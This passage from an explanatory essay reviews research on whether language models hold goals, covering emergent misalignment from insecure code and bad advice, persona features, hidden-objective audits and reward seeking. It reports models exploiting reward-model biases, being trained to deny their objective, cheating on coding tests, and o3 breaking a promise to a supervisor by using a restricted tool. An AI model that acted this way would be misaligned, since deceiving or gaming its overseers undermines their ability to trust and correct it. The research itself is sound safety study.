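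This control may not work in smaller models. When Nadaf trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-14B on each kind of insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after the ordinary version and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational one. The first training step favoured misaligned answers slightly more with the ordinary version, but this difference didn't appear in the finished models' answers.

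*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) gives better evidence that the effect is general. The team trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. For example, when a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

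The effect also appeared when the researchers rewarded another model, o3-mini, for giving incorrect answers rather than showing it examples of them. Because a reward is only a number, the model had no malicious text to copy.

Mixing in other training data can prevent the spread. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six smaller models on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary conversations, and only one became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18%. The ordinary conversations may have kept the shared variable near its old value, forcing the network to learn the bad advice through a narrower link.

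### Ten features out of two million

To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues split its activations into 2.1 million features, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Claude. They took the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after training on incorrect answers, amplified each one in the original model, and kept the ten that most affected misalignment.

The strongest of the ten features, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity rose even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although models trained on that data gave no misaligned answers. An intervening variable could behave like this if a small change in it were too weak to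 alter any response.

But one variable isn't enough to explain the results. If it were, training sets might differ in how strongly they affected it, but they should all produce the same mixture of bad behaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention wanting control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. As the diagonal products in the chimpanzee example show, a single variable can't produce this crossed pattern. The features differ in the same way. Amplifying the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, whereas amplifying a feature for sarcasm did lead to factual errors.

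Each additional variable reduces the saving in links. Wang and colleagues had nine training sets (eight subjects and code), and their test questions fell into eight categories, such as health and power-seeking. If each variable is connected to everything, the count is:

| Connection between nine training sets and eight kinds of question | Links |
|---|---|
| Separate links | 72 |
| One variable | 17 |
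| Four variables | 68 |
| Five variables | 85 |
| Ten variables | 170 |

Ten variables would reduce the number of links only if most of them had few connections. Some connections seem to be missing, such as from the toxic persona to factual errors, but nobody has mapped them all. The ten features also overlap, so they may amount to fewer than ten variables.

### The same heads in three models

Another way to look for a shared variable is to compare models trained on different data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the parts that move information between words, by how strongly each pushed the activations towards those typical of misaligned answers. The same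 three heads ranked in the top five in all three copies.

They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers before and after this replacement, and the average share when they replaced random heads from the same layers instead.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
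|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three causes therefore act partly through the same components. But the comparison used only nine questions, and the medical result shows that much of the misalignment can also arise in other ways.

Nadaf looked for the variable in a model before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. These differences were similar across four subjects, including code.

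Removing this part of the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The first result is weaker than it looks because the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so it had nothing to generalize to other questions. The second shows that this part of the activations can cause misaligned answers, though one might expect that from a variable for "the speaker is reckless".

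Researchers can also construct a shared variable for a trait they choose. Anthropic's persona vector method, published in 2025, starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the vector is the difference between the average activations in two groups of answers, one that shows the trait and one that doesn't. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait, and developers can measure it to detect when training is changing the model's character. Other researchers have made ten such vectors, one for each end of five standard personality traits. These are good examples of shared variables that aren't goals, since being extraverted doesn't mean wanting any particular outcome.

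### Villains, satire and answer length

Lurz's recipe for building a behaviour-reading twin also works for language models, though this use is new. For any claim that a shared variable is a goal, one can construct a twin in which the same variable is something else.

For emergent misalignment, the claim would be that the model wants to harm people. One alternative is that it has taken on a type of character, such as a cartoon villain. Wang and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. They suggest that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice amplified some of them. Another alternative is that the model has adopted a genre. Six of their ten features relate to sarcasm, and three more to fiction or first-person narrative. Bad advice is common in satire, so a model might give it without representing anyone as wanting harm.

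Nadaf tested a version of the genre twin by comparing the reckless-speaker variable with variables for style and topic. About 82% of the reckless-speaker variable lay outside the style variable, and 90% lay outside the topic variable. This makes tone of voice an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out satire, which involves more than tone.

Some of the evidence may also depend on a much simpler feature of the text, such as its length. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to remove the misalignment that insecure code had caused, as if the examples had reset a single variable. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw similar recoveries with financial advice, in one case after only 40 good examples. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.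 Wang and colleagues used different data, so length may not explain their result, but the finding shows that a fast change in many answers can have a cause that is neither a goal nor a character.

A researcher could separate a goal from these twins by making the usual means stop working. Suppose a user mentions always doing the opposite of what the model advises. A model that wants to harm the user should now give good advice, while a model that is only writing satire should go on giving bad advice. A model playing a clever villain might also switch to good advice, but on the role-play view, the goal would be the character's. The misalignment scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because a judge scores each answer only for how harmful it is.

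### Biases left out of training

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), came closer to giving a model a goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models make mistakes, and Marks and colleagues invented about fifty such mistakes. For instance, their fictional reward models gave higher ratings to recipes that contained chocolate. The language model first read documents describing these mistakes. Further training on all but five of them taught it to exploit those it was trained on, and it exploited the remaining five as well.

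In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B and also found that the model exploited the held-out biases.

The held-out biases, like the coloured bucket in Povinelli and Vonk's proposed test, are meant to rule out separately learned rules. Learning 46 separate habits would not explain why the model acquired five more, but learning to do whatever reward models favour would, because the model had been trained on text describing what they favour.

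However, the documents also allow a rival explanation. The model may have learned from them how AI systems like itself behave, including that they put chocolate in recipes. The later training could then have taught it to act like those systems, without giving it the aim of getting a high rating. This explanation predicts the held-out behaviour equally well.

Sheshadri and colleagues found one feature that was active when the model put unnecessary decimals in numbers, recommended films or urged people to vote, all biases on the list. The feature was also active when the model read the documents, which suggests a shared variable, but both the goal and the twin would connect the behaviour to the documents. The feature also responded to chemistry in the original model, so it isn't specific to rewards.

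The model's secrecy doesn't help to decide between them either. The researchers had trained the model directly to deny its objective, so its denials are another trained response, even though hiding an aim from people who might remove it looks like choosing a new means to an end.

A better test used biases that were in none of the documents. The model read a news article reporting that a reward model preferred, for example, bullet points, and then answered an unrelated question. Other versions of the article attributed the same preference to somebody else, such as a mathematician. A model that wants high ratings should use bullet points mainly in the first case, because the other versions give it no reason to. In the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, the difference between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama model, the increase was small and could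 have been due to chance. The original model therefore shows some sign of a goal, and the Llama replication hardly any, even though both exploited the held-out biases.

### Changing what the model thinks is rewarded

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether models try to satisfy the grader, the automated process that scores their work during training. A capable model may recognise a statement about rewards in its prompt as a test, so the researchers implanted the belief by training on synthetic documents, the method that Slocum and colleagues used for false facts.

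The experiment used two copies of a model. One was trained on documents in which the grader rewards a certain way of writing code and the company's leadership prefers another. The second was trained on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. Since both sets of documents covered the same two ways of writing code, any difference between the copies can't come from more exposure to one way than the other, and should show whose preference they follow.

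They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in training, before any safety training. In one task, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
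|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A habit of finishing tasks, or of keeping promises, would give the same rate in both columns. In the documents, the leadership always preferred the option the grader didn't reward, so the two copies of each version also held opposite beliefs about the leadership. A model that followed the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the second column. The late version mostly did whatever it thought the grader rewarded, as Bennett's principle predicts if it wants the reward. On coding tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences also grew during training, while the model's responses to conflicts between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less.

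The team also tested the method on models whose goals they knew. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, an online summary of the study, describes training three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, each copy mostly followed the party it had been trained to please, though the copy trained to please users did so less strongly. As in the example of the clinic and the painters, the same swap of beliefs therefore had opposite effects on models with different goals, a reversal that a topic or a style wouldn't produce.

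The researchers distinguish the goal from a narrow habit of cheating, such as always skipping difficult tests. A model with that habit can earn high rewards without representing a grader. Redwood Research had independently trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding problems. The grader's preferences influenced one point of coding style by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in this copy. The implanted documents didn't mention the tricks the copy had learned, so it had probably learned something broader.

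A version of the self-description twin remains. A model may know that training tends to make AI systems do what graders reward. After reading that the grader rewards honesty, it could expect systems like itself to be honest and act that way without wanting the reward. To separate this twin from a goal, the documents could describe a grader that rewards honesty and systems that stayed dishonest throughout training. Honest behavior would then suggest that the model wants the reward, since a model imitating its own description should be dishonest.

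Højmark and colleagues also don't try to distinguish wanting reward for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to the model.

### A key with no door

Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a model pursues a goal they give it. Some compare what the model achieves with what its abilities would allow, and others ask how well an assumed goal predicts its actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also look for the model's beliefs, because an agent with a mistaken map can walk into a wall while trying to reach its goal.

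In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid of squares, one step at a time, to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, so it hadn't just learned to go in a fixed direction, such as up and to the right. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time.

Here the usual means was blocked and the model used another, as we would expect if it had a goal. But a habit of picking up keys, which are nearly always useful in games, could also explain this. To test that explanation, the researchers removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the key on 17% of runs. A model with only the goal should hardly ever make a detour for the key, while one with only the habit should pick it up about as often as before. The model therefore seems to have mostly followed the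 goal, with some influence from the habit. In another version, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one passed a useless key. The model collected the key on 67% of runs.

The evidence from inside the network is less clear. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model often had the right goal and the wrong map. But in an open grid, two of the four possible moves are often correct, so many mistakes would count as correct by chance even on an unrelated map. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one. Copying activations between runs changed the model's moves only when the researchers copied them at every layer at once, so they haven't yet found a compact variable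 for the goal.

The goal in this experiment also came from the prompt, so the experiment shows that a model can pursue a goal flexibly, but not that it has a goal when nobody supplies one.

### Five hundred outcomes on one scale

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, makes the broadest claim that models have values of their own. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 language models which outcome they would prefer in each of many pairs.

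The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs. If a model gives each outcome a single value and prefers the one with the higher value, those 500 values can predict its choice in every pair. This works only if the model's preferences don't go in circles, as when it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1% of sets.

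This is a large simplification, but the scale may not measure what the model wants. Ranking the descriptions by length would also produce no circular preferences. More plausibly, the scale could track how pleasant each outcome sounds, or how often people write that they would like it. Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' preferences become more similar as the models get larger, which they attribute to overlapping training text. We would expect this too if the scale tracked pleasantness or how often people write that they would like an outcome.

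They also found that when larger models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Larger models also valued intermediate steps roughly according to where those steps were likely to lead. Someone with goals would do both, but steps that usually lead to good outcomes also tend to sound good, so the models may be responding to how the steps sound. A stronger test would let a model choose between actions. It should choose the action that leads to the outcome it ranks higher, and switch when it learns that the other action now leads there, even when the task doesn't ask for its preferences.

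Critics also doubt that there is a single scale. The order of the options can affect a model's choice, and *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first one. Llama 3.3 70B showed a smaller effect, and GPT-4o showed little or none. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. This removes the bias from the ranking, but it can hide how much the bias matters. Suppose that a model chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% of the time when A comes second. Pooling gives 60%, so A ranks higher, even though the model chose the first option 80% of the time.

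*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews studies in which models' answers to questionnaires about values also changed with the language, the answer format or the order of the questions. The review includes the best counterevidence, which is that the preferences in the study of 500 outcomes stayed coherent when the questions were rephrased or translated into seven languages. Larger models may therefore be more stable than the questionnaires suggest, at least when the questions all have the same form.

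Changing the form of the question is a harder test. Suppose a model answers that it would pay $150 for a hotel room with a view and $120 for the same room without one. If both answers come from one scale, it should also answer that a $30 discount would make up for losing the view. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes this kind of comparison and finds that the answers don't reliably agree. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites studies in which models' stated values differed substantially from those their choices implied.

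A model might also have several scales, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) concludes from repeated choices by the same model. Each extra scale for the 500 outcomes adds 500 values, still far fewer than the 124,750 pairs. The harder problem is predicting which scale the model will use. If this depends on the setting, so that a model ranks outcomes one way as a medical assistant and another way as a salesperson, each scale could represent the stable preferences of one character. If it changes with the order of the options, the scale is a poor guide to what the model will do.
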